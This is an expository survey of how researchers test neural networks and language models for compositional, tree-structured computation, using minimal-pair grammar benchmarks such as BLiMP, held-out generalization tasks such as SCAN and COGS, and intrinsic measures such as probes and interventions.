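# Behavioural tests and intrinsic measures of compositional, hierarchical computation in neural networks

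## Compositional computation, and two ways to look for it

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how those parts combine. Linguists use it to explain why people who know the words and grammar of a language can understand sentences they have never seen before. Neural networks, the trained systems behind today's language models, also handle new sentences, but their standard designs don't have the principle built in. Whether a given network still computes this way is an empirical question, which researchers study by testing what the network can do or by examining what happens inside it.

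The principle is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, although he never formulated it explicitly. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) report in *From Frege to chatGPT* that his former student Rudolf Carnap did so and named it after him. They also distinguish two readings of the principle. The first concerns meaning itself and holds if the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, however anyone arrives at it. The second concerns a process and holds only if speakers actually assemble the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. A language can satisfy the first reading even if some of its users don't satisfy the second.

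### Trees, constituents and systematicity

In the usual analysis of "John loves Mary", "loves" combines with "Mary", and "John" then combines with the result. Linguists write this as [John [loves Mary]]. It can be drawn as a tree, with the words at the tips, "loves Mary" at a branching point and the whole sentence at the root. A span is any run of neighbouring words, and a constituent is a span that forms one unit in the tree. "Loves Mary" and "John loves" are both spans, but only "loves Mary" is a constituent. Grammarians defend such claims with tests such as replacement. "Does" can replace "loves Mary" (Who loves Mary? John does), but no ordinary word can replace "John loves". How much these tests prove depends on the theory of syntax behind them, which matters for any measure that needs a correct tree to compare a network with.

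If every branching point has two branches, the principle becomes an equation. Let m(s) be the meaning of an expression s whose left and right parts are l and r. Then

m(s) = φ(m(l), m(r))

where φ is a fixed way of combining two meanings. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, use this form, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague. For the example, m(loves Mary) = φ(m(loves), m(Mary)), and m(John loves Mary) = φ(m(John), m(loves Mary)). A computation that follows this order, combining small units into larger ones step by step along a tree, is hierarchical, or tree-structured.

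φ takes only two meanings as input, so nothing outside a span can alter the result, and "loves Mary" must mean the same in every sentence that contains it. How those two meanings were built doesn't affect the result either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls this the local version of the principle. In the weaker global version, the rules and meanings further down the tree can still affect the result.

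Natural languages don't always follow the equation, because pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words take part of their meaning from context. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, give the example "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", where the reader can tell from "steel beam" that the crane is a machine. Semanticists usually preserve the principle by treating the bird and the machine as two representations that sound the same. But a network receives the same word in both cases, so one that handles English well will depart from the equation somewhere. It therefore makes more sense to ask how closely a network follows the equation than whether it does.

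Systematicity is the property that a system that can process "John loves Mary" can also process "Mary loves John". The two sentences have the same words and the same kind of syntax tree, so a system that composes one already has everything it needs to compose the other. The term comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which contrasts this ability with memorising a phrase book, where a traveller can learn one line without knowing the next. They also argued that the mind could not be a neural network of the kind studied at the time.

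### Recurrent networks and transformers

A neural network represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by, until the outputs are correct on a large set of examples. A hidden state is the network's vector for a word or sequence at a given layer.

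A recurrent network takes the words one at a time and keeps a single hidden state, which it updates at each word. In the simplest kind, one of several that Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied, the update is

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before that word, W, U and b are weights, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. Everything the network retains of the sentence so far has to fit into h. The first word can affect how the network processes the twentieth only if h keeps some information about the first word through all the updates in between.

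*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design of most current language models. Instead of a running state, it keeps a hidden state for every word and updates them all in parallel. The central operation, attention, gives word i the new vector Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each vⱼ is a vector computed from word j, and the weight aᵢⱼ is large when a comparison of the two words' states gives a good match. The weights for each word i add up to one. A single layer can thus carry information from any word to any other at any distance, while a recurrent network needs a number of steps that grows with the length of the sentence. In models that produce text one word at a time, however, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The transformer receives word order as an extra input, a vector for each position, but it isn't given a tree.

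Some network designs force tree-structured computation. A tree-structured network receives a tree along with the sentence and applies one learned function at every branching point, from the words up to the root. That function is a φ in the sense of the equation, with vectors as meanings. In a transformer, by contrast, the vector for "Mary" can take in information about "John" in the first layer, whether or not the network ever forms a representation of "loves Mary". A recurrent network has already merged "John" and "loves" into one state before it reads "Mary". Training might well produce tree-structured computation in either design, but we can't tell from the architecture alone whether it has.

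### One sum, two procedures

Arithmetic with brackets is a cleaner case than English because every fully bracketed expression has exactly one tree and one value. Changing the tree can change the value even when the numbers stay in the same order. For example, 8 − (3 − 1) is 6, but (8 − 3) − 1 is 4. Hupkes and colleagues used such expressions as a miniature language and described two procedures for solving them from left to right.

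One procedure, called recursive, solves the innermost bracket first. When it reaches the bracket in 8 − (3 − 1), it stores the 8 and the minus sign, works out 3 − 1 = 2, then retrieves what it stored and computes 8 − 2 = 6. The other procedure, called cumulative, keeps a running total and never sets a number aside. It has to keep track of signs, because a minus in front of a bracket flips every sign inside it.

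| Just read | Bracket first | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| − ( | 8 set aside, to subtract from | 8; subtract the next number |
| 3 | 8 set aside; 3 | 5 |
| − | 8 set aside; 3, subtract the next number | 5; add the next number |
| 1 | 8 set aside; 2 | 6 |
| ) | 6 | 6 |

Since a − (b − c) equals a − b + c, both procedures give the right answer to every expression built from whole numbers, plus, minus and brackets, but their intermediate values differ. After the 3, the bracket-first procedure holds 8 and 3 separately, while the running total is 5. Only the bracket-first procedure ever computes 2, the value of the constituent (3 − 1). So only that procedure is hierarchical, even though the language both evaluate is compositional.

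A behavioural test assesses a model using only its outputs, or the probabilities it assigns, on chosen inputs. Here it would mean setting sums and marking the answers, and both procedures would score 100%. An intrinsic measure assesses the structure of a model's internal representations or computation. Here it would mean stopping after the 3 and checking which numbers are in memory. Murty and colleagues call behavioural tests "inherently extrinsic" because they ignore how the model gets its answers. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, similarly distinguish a model's systematic behaviour from the systematic representations that may or may not underlie it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a similar distinction for grammars. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate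 the same sentences but give them different trees, and strongly equivalent if the trees match too.

Behavioural tests can still distinguish composing from memorising if they use new material. Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. A speaker might master it by learning the twenty words and how to combine them, or by memorising all hundred sentences with their meanings. Both kinds of speaker behave alike on those sentences, but if each learns a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker who composes will understand that name with the other nine predicates. New material does not distinguish the two ways of doing sums, because both work correctly on any expression. Only their mistakes might differ. The bracket-first procedure must store a number for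 each open bracket and the running total need not, so, as Hupkes and colleagues note, the two should make mistakes on different expressions when memory is limited or noisy.

Nefdt and Potts draw a finer distinction here, between three kinds of compositionality. Outcome compositionality requires only that inputs and outputs look compositional. State compositionality requires that a compositional analysis of the structure exist, whether or not anyone carries it out. Process compositionality requires that the system perform the corresponding computation. The running total has outcome and state compositionality but not process compositionality.

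### Three targets of an intrinsic measure

The table lists what each procedure for the sums has in memory. A network instead has a vector of unlabelled numbers, and an investigator must infer what they stand for. The vector has 15 numbers in the recurrent networks that Hupkes and colleagues trained, and 512 in the standard version of the original transformer. Some intrinsic measures are used to infer what the hidden states encode, others what the network uses, and others what function the whole process approximates.

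To find out what hidden states encode, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from them. If a probe can recover the running total after every symbol, the hidden states encode the running total. But what a probe finds depends partly on what the probe itself can compute. In the bracket example, a state that holds 8 and 3 separately contains enough information to work out 5, so a probe that can subtract would output 5 under either procedure. Recovering the 8 is better evidence of which procedure the network used, because 8 can't be worked out from 5 alone.

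A property can also be decodable from a model's representations without the model relying on it, as Vegner and colleagues stress. Showing what the network uses requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing its internal state to see how the output changes. Suppose one adds 2 to the latest number in memory just after the network reads the 3. In the running-total procedure, the total goes from 5 to 7, and the final answer rises from 6 to 8. In the bracket-first procedure, the same change turns the 3 into a 5, and the answer falls from 6 to 8 − (5 − 1) = 4. If the change had no effect on the answer, the number would be a copy that no later step uses.

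The remaining target is the function that the whole process approximates, so the question is whether some tree-structured computation would produce nearly the same values as the network, whatever steps the network takes. The comparison has to cover the values of the parts as well as the final answers, because the two ways of doing sums give the same final answers. The criterion, from the equation for m, is that a constituent's value must not depend on what surrounds it. If the 8 in the example is changed to a 9, the bracket-first procedure still has 2 as its current value after the 1, but the running total changes from 6 to 7. Murty and colleagues based their measure for transformers on this idea, looking for the tree whose constituents have vectors that change least with context.

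A measure of this kind does not show whether a transformer's attention follows a tree. Murty and colleagues point out that a transformer can compute a tree-like function even when its attention weights look nothing like a tree. In "red apples are delicious", for example, every word may attend to every other, yet the vectors for "red apples" may be almost the same as if the phrase stood alone. This could happen if the contributions from outside the phrase are tiny or cancel in a later layer. On their account, a transformer whose attention did follow a tree would also compute a tree-like function. Scattered attention is therefore only weak evidence against tree-structured computation.

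## Grammar tests with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. Researchers use such pairs as a behavioural test for hierarchical computation because some rules of grammar depend on a sentence's syntactic tree and not on the order of its words. The usual example is English subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" doesn't affect the verb, although it is right next to it.

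### Scoring a pair

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The tester computes this product for both sentences in a pair, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher value. The model's score is the percentage of pairs it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

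Suppose a test compares "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". After the first five words, which are the same in both sentences and so contribute equally, a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.04 (invented numbers). If "on the table" is equally likely after either verb, the grammatical sentence is 1.5 times as probable as the other, and the model passes. It would also pass with 0.0401 against 0.04, since the size of the gap doesn't count.

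Some studies compare the probabilities of only the two verbs, others those of the full sentences, and the results can differ. A model that gave the correct verb "are" a probability of 0.04 and "is" 0.06 would fail the verb comparison. But if "on the table" had a probability of 0.003 after "are" and 0.001 after "is", the full sentences would score 0.00012 and 0.00006 (leaving out the shared words before the verb), and the model would pass the full-sentence comparison.

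A sentence's probability depends on what it is about as well as on its grammar, so a probability threshold is an unreliable test of grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with the strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". People on Earth rarely talk about several moons, so "The moons emerge" may be less probable than an ungrammatical string about one moon. Comparing two sentences with the same message largely avoids this problem.

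How much we can infer from a pass depends on which other rules would also pass. A hierarchical rule finds the constituent that serves as the subject, such as [the keys [to the cabinet]], and uses the number of its main noun. A nearest-noun rule uses the number of the last noun before the verb. Both rules choose "is" after "The key", but after "The keys to the cabinet" the hierarchical rule chooses "are" and the nearest-noun rule chooses "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject's main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number. A rule that uses the first noun in the sentence also chooses "are" here, so other sentences are needed to exclude it.

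| Start of sentence | First-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is | are |
| The bankers knew the officer … | smile | smiles | smiles |
| The banker knows the keys to the cabinet … | is | is | are |

### Agreement in real and nonsense sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested agreement on sentences from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM to read a sentence up to a present-tense verb and predict whether that verb was singular or plural. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what stays in its hidden state. The trained network was wrong on only 0.83% of about 1.21 million new sentences.

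That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second LSTM that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time. So around 95% of ordinary cases can be solved without any verbs, prepositions or words like "that", which carry most of the information about the tree. The two networks differed much more on the hard cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM's error rate was about 6%, against 46.4% for the noun-only network. With four attractors, the error rates were 17.6% and 84%, respectively.

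The full LSTM was therefore using more than the sequence of nouns. It seems to have depended heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word such as "that" and 25% if it didn't, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are …".

These results came from networks trained directly on agreement. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. Its error rate was 6.78%, worse than the noun-only network's, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion weights still got 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words doesn't provide enough information to learn this kind of rule.

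Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, disputed that conclusion and fixed a flaw in the test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" without using the tree, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences in four languages from corpora annotated by linguists, with at least three words between the two that had to agree, and replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The second verb must still be singular, but a network can't use the meaning of the words to work that out.

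The baseline was a 5-gram model, which uses counts of short word sequences to estimate each word's probability from only the previous four words. The LSTMs were trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
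| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense versions, only slightly above the network. Gulordava and colleagues also ran their LSTM on the 2016 test sentences, where it did far better than the Google model and nearly as well as the directly trained network. The earlier failure seems to reflect how those models were built and tuned, not a limit on what a network can learn from predicting words.

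The English evidence is weaker than it looks from the average, and it comes from 41 original sentences of two types. In the type that tests tree structure most directly, an embedded clause separates the verb from its subject. Accuracy on these sentences fell from 89.6% to 68.7% after word swaps made them nonsensical. The average fell by only seven points because accuracy on the other type, two verbs joined by a conjunction, rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Many of the original sentences of that type were ambiguous, and swapping the words tended to remove the ambiguity. In Italian, accuracy across an embedded clause hardly changed (93.3% and 92.5%), which is much stronger evidence that the LSTM used more than word meanings.

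### Constructed sentences

Difficult structures are rare in real text, and the other cues in real sentences are uncontrolled. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore generated their test sentences from templates. A template lists the words that can fill each slot in a sentence, and a program produces every combination. This gave them about 350,000 sentence pairs.

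They included all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns in sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles". Matching the verb to the nearest noun therefore gets exactly half the pairs right, and so does always choosing the singular. They also included sentences like the one about the bankers and the officer, where matching the verb to the first noun is wrong. They trained an LSTM with Gulordava and colleagues' settings on 90 million words of Wikipedia and compared it with a 5-gram model and with people recruited online. The scores are again percentages.

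| Pair | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 79 | 96 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | 99 | 79 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 55 | 50 | 87 |

The 99% in the second row rules out the first-noun rule as an explanation of this LSTM's behaviour. The scores in the rows below it count against a hierarchical rule, which would score the same whatever stood between subject and verb. On relative clauses like the one in the fourth row, the LSTM got 83% right when both nouns were singular but only 18% when the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular. It got about 50% right in the other two combinations. This pattern looks like a mixture of the nearest-noun rule and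 a general bias towards singular verbs.

Marvin and Linzen think their sentences were harder than those Gulordava and colleagues could find in annotated text. Accuracy also varied by verb. Even with the subject right beside the verb, it was 100% for "is" and "are" but 60% for "swims", which shouldn't happen if agreement is an abstract rule. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) later tested a much wider set of verbs and found that language models still had trouble with verbs they were unlikely to produce. The same models did produce correctly inflected verbs with high probability, because they did well on most of the verbs they were likely to produce.

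Templates can also introduce cues of their own. Words such as "ever" normally need a negative word higher in the syntax tree, so "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" isn't. On such pairs people scored 98%, the LSTM 40% and the 5-gram model 6%. The models probably scored low because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students", which raised the probability they gave to the ungrammatical sentence. Their low scores are therefore as poor a measure of grammatical knowledge as high scores would be if a cue had favoured the grammatical sentence.

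### BLiMP and the scores of transformers

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, applied the template method to a much wider range of English grammar. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 categories. Its vocabulary has over 3,000 words, while Marvin and Linzen's had under 200. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one, which limits the influence of length and word frequency. The categories come from linguistic theory, though Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that the agreement categories also share units inside seven open models.

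BLiMP's breadth guards against reading too much into results on one construction. Some of its sets test whether a model links a question word to its gap, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "find" has no object because "what" supplies it. The models mostly passed when the bad sentence lacked a required gap, but failed when it had a gap where none was allowed, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model that had learned the connection between question words and gaps should pass both, so Warstadt and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from any single set.

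Overall, a 5-gram model scored 61.2%, an LSTM 69.8% and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, 81.5%. Individual people scored 88.6%. GPT-2 came close to people on subject-verb agreement, with 89.0% against 90.9%, but an attractor still lowered its accuracy by 22 points. It did worst on islands, which are phrases that a question word can't move out of, scoring 70.6% against 84.9% for people. "Which is John fixing bikes?" is one of the ungrammatical sentences in that category.

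Transformers have improved a good deal since. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies up to July 2025, reports that the best transformer equals or beats the human score in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories, although the median model is still below 75% on islands and quantifiers. The strongest model with complete results was RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words and so can use the words on both sides of a position. Models like it don't directly compute the product of next-word probabilities defined above, so testers usually hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words.

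Models can now score well without enormous amounts of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares models trained on roughly as much language as a child or adolescent encounters. The best of them, GPT-BERT, scores 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The 10-million-word version matches GPT-2, which was trained on billions of words.

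Whether a model has reached human level depends on which human score one uses. The 88.6% is how often a single person chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as grammatical. When Warstadt and colleagues took the majority choice of 20 people for each pair, agreement with the labels rose to 96.4%. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the higher score may be the fairer standard. Lapses of attention probably account for part of the difference, so a model that beats 88.6% may only be more consistent than a single person.

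### Simple models that pass

Passing a test is evidence of hierarchical computation only if models without it tend to fail. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, checked this for a test by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019). The test used template sentences rather than minimal pairs, but its reasoning was similar. It measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high for unexpected words. Prasad et al. trained LSTMs a little further on 20 sentences of one structure, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", and measured how far surprisal fell on new sentences of the same structure and of different ones. Surprisal fell further for the same structure, and they took this as evidence that the LSTMs represented structure.

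Kodner and Gupta got the same kind of result from n-gram models that see at most four words at a time. For six of the seven sentence types, the fall was larger when the test sentences had the same structure as the extra training sentences. They then repeated the test on the LSTMs from the original experiment, but shuffled the words of each extra training sentence to destroy its structure while keeping its vocabulary. Six of the seven types again showed the effect. Sentences built from one template tend to share short word sequences and similar kinds of words, and either similarity was enough to pass the test.

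The n-gram result is more damaging than the LSTM result, because the LSTMs learned from ordinary text before Kodner and Gupta gave them shuffled sentences and may well have picked up some syntax. The shuffling shows only that the effect doesn't depend on that syntax. Both baselines produced smaller effects than the original models, but the original study set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, so a small one counted as a pass.

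*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection to BLiMP and to Zorro, a similar benchmark with simpler vocabulary. It compares BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same material, one using words and the other using parts of speech. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on about a third of BLiMP's 67.

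They also wrote a simple rule for each set that doesn't use trees. One Zorro set can be solved perfectly by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the", and another by looking for "more" or "fewer". In BLiMP's subject-verb sets, the subject is always the first noun, even in the sets with attractors, so matching the verb to the first noun is enough. These rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2's score.

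This doesn't mean that GPT-2 uses such rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could look at the answers and write a different rule for every set, while a language model isn't told which set a sentence belongs to. The 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues trained on 3.1 billion words of news is a fairer comparison, because it also had to learn from text. It reached only 61.2%, and was far below chance on the agreement sets with attractors. A high score on those sets therefore can't be explained by short word sequences, but it could still come from the first-noun rule, which Marvin and Linzen's sentences about bankers and officers could already test in 2018.

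Another control changes the language instead of the model. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural languages, including one with every sentence reversed, and still found high accuracy on agreement. The reversed-language result is a weaker objection to using agreement as a test of hierarchy than it may seem, because a reversed sentence has the same constituents as the original in mirror order, and a network could still be using them.

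### Harder and better balanced pairs

Defenders of these tests can reply that the faults lie in particular sentences, not in the method, and that each new test set can remove unwanted cues found in earlier ones. Using nonsense words and the four-way balance of singular and plural both removed cues in this way. Researchers have continued this work since BLiMP, but in separate directions, and removing one cue often leaves others.

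Much recent work has aimed to broaden coverage. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends minimal pairs to 101 languages, with over 128,000 pairs, but tests only agreement. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "ever" in several languages, using naturalistic sentences instead of templates. BLiMP's 7,000 pairs on this topic all test "ever" itself, so a model could do well on them having learned only about that word.

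A balanced test sometimes needs more than two sentences. For islands, Warstadt and colleagues recommend four sentences, which vary separately whether there is an island and whether a question word has moved. An island may lower a sentence's probability a little by itself, and so may a long distance between a question word and its gap. The evidence for the grammatical rule is that moving the question word out of the island lowers the probability by more than the sum of these two effects. BLiMP's format can't measure this difference, because it records only which of two sentences has the higher probability.

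Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend testing models on sentences that linguists wrote by hand. Their dataset, LI-Adger, has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight plausible sentences of each type and ratings from many native speakers. The models they tested fell further short of human performance on LI-Adger than models do on BLiMP. Yet a trigram model, which uses only the two previous words, did about as well as BabyBERTa once the researchers corrected its scores for sentence length and word frequency. It also came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. The harder sentences therefore lowered scores but didn't separate these small transformers from a model that can't represent a tree.

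Sentences of one type have the same structure and differ only in some of their words, so ratings based on structure should be similar within a type. Human ratings within a type varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the transformers' ratings varied by 0.451 to 0.554. Word choice evidently affected the models' probabilities more than people's judgments, much as "swims" had affected the LSTM's probabilities in 2018.

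PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test set that Bazin and colleagues include in their comparison, focuses on constructions that children rarely hear but still master, such as certain questions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely above chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't improve the score on questions. These models are small, and the much larger ones that do best on BLiMP may do considerably better.

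## Tests on new combinations of known parts

A language model trained on ordinary text may have already seen much of a minimal pair. Another family of behavioural tests deals with this by controlling the training data. The experimenter keeps every example of certain combinations of words or structures out of training, then tests the model on those combinations. Researchers call success compositional generalization, meaning that the model correctly handles new combinations of parts it saw in training. The reasoning is the same as in Evans's thought experiment, where a speaker who has memorised whole sentences can't use a new name with other predicates.

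Most of these tests use artificial data. A program generates inputs and their correct outputs from a small grammar, and a sequence-to-sequence model learns to produce the output for each input. Its encoder processes the input, and its decoder generates the output one symbol at a time. An answer usually counts as correct only if every symbol matches. For comparison, experimenters also measure in-domain accuracy, the accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data.

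### Three artificial tasks

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions it stands for. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. In one split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, along with all kinds of commands for walking, running and looking. The test set contains every longer command with "jump", such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks. The best scored 99.8% on a random fifth of the commands, but the best score on the "jump" split was 1.2%.

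On a matching split for "turn left", however, the best network scored 90.3%, probably because LTURN occurs in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only as the output of "jump". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this explanation by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK. A transformer then scored almost perfectly, although the word "jump" still occurred only on its own in training. Even on the "turn left" split, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", which is hard to reconcile with a general rule for "and".

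*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduces PCFG SET, a dataset of instructions for editing strings of letters. The instructions can be nested to any depth, which SCAN's grammar doesn't allow. The correct output for "append swap F G H , repeat I J" is H G F I J I J, because "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the two results. In one split, four pairs of functions, including "append swap", never occur side by side in training, though each function occurs in other contexts. Another split trains on inputs with up to eight functions and tests on inputs with nine or more.

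A transformer scored 92% in-domain, 72% on the new pairs and 50% on the longer inputs. An LSTM scored 79%, 53% and 30%. The drop on new pairs is surprising, since a high in-domain score on this task already seems to require recombining functions. One explanation from Hupkes and colleagues is that the networks learn some pairs of functions as single units, which works as long as every pair occurs in training.

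Another test compared each network's answer to a whole expression with its answer when it was forced to process the parts separately first. A network that solved the innermost function first, as in the bracket-first procedure for sums, should give the same answer both ways. The transformer's two answers matched only 54% of the time and the LSTM's 46%, which supports the idea that the networks divided the inputs into different units. This test uses only outputs, but it reveals more about the procedure than a count of correct answers does.

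Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to English. Their task is to turn a sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. In slightly simplified notation, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄) AND cake(x₄)

Each number is the position of a word, counting from zero. The agent does the eating, and the theme is what it eats. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test set uses it as an object, in sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test set covers 21 such cases, with 1,000 sentences each.

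Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM, which scored 96–99% in-domain and 16–35% on the held-out cases. Most of the held-out cases are lexical, pairing a familiar word with a familiar structure in which it never appeared in training. Three are structural, meaning the sentence structure itself is new. One of these uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, when they appeared only as objects in training. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training. All three networks scored at or near zero on the structural cases.

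These older scores come from small networks trained only on the task. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) described the "jump" split as solved by specialised methods, but not yet by conventional networks. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), Sun, Williams and Hupkes got 95.0% on "jump" and 82.9% on the held-out part of COGS with T5, a general-purpose transformer that Google had pretrained on web text. Longer outputs remained hard for T5, which scored only 14.1% on SCAN's length split.

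### Hadley's three levels

A high score on a held-out split means little unless we know how much the test items differ from the training data. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity to describe this difference, and Vegner and colleagues apply them to these datasets.

A learner with weak systematicity can process familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already occurred in the same syntactic position. For example, it can process "Mary loves John" after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". A learner with quasi-systematicity can also process new sentences with embedded clauses, again provided each word is in a position it has held before. A learner with strong systematicity can process words in positions they never held in training, in both simple sentences and embedded clauses.

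The table shows the level each split requires, according to Vegner and colleagues' analysis, and the highest average percentage score in the original paper.

| Held out of training | In-domain | Held-out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump" in longer commands | 99.8 | 1.2 | strong, without recursion |
| SCAN: "turn left" in longer commands | 99.8 | 90.3 | strong, without recursion |
| SCAN: more than 22 actions | 99.8 | 20.8 | at least quasi |
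| PCFG SET: four pairs of functions | 92 | 72 | weak |
| PCFG SET: nine or more functions | 92 | 50 | at least quasi |
| COGS: 21 cases | 99 | 35 | strong |

SCAN's random split probably requires only weak systematicity, the lowest of Hadley's levels, so the 99.8% in-domain score isn't evidence of anything stronger. The 72% accuracy on new pairs of functions in PCFG SET is more worrying than it looks, because the functions had probably already occurred in most of the positions where the test put them. That means the networks were making many mistakes even at Hadley's lowest level.

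Vegner and colleagues count all of COGS as a test of strong systematicity, but its lexical cases may be easier than this implies. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that these cases only require learning to fill fixed templates. The structure of "The baby liked the hedgehog" is familiar from training, so a model only has to fill a familiar slot with a noun that is new to that position. These cases still meet Hadley's definition, which requires words to appear in new positions but doesn't require the whole structure to be new.

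The mixture also makes COGS's overall score misleading. Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model could score 86% without getting a single structural item right. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports scores from earlier work that match this pattern nearly exactly, with T5 scoring 83% overall, 97% on the lexical cases, and 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. The structural scores are therefore best read separately when studying hierarchical computation. Murty and colleagues have also measured how tree-like the internal computation of transformers trained on COGS is.

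### Training data that fit two rules

With held-out splits like these, the experimenter assumes that the training data support only one right answer. In a different design, the experimenter deliberately trains a model on data that fit both a hierarchical rule and a rule based on word order, then tests which rule it follows on inputs where the two give different answers.

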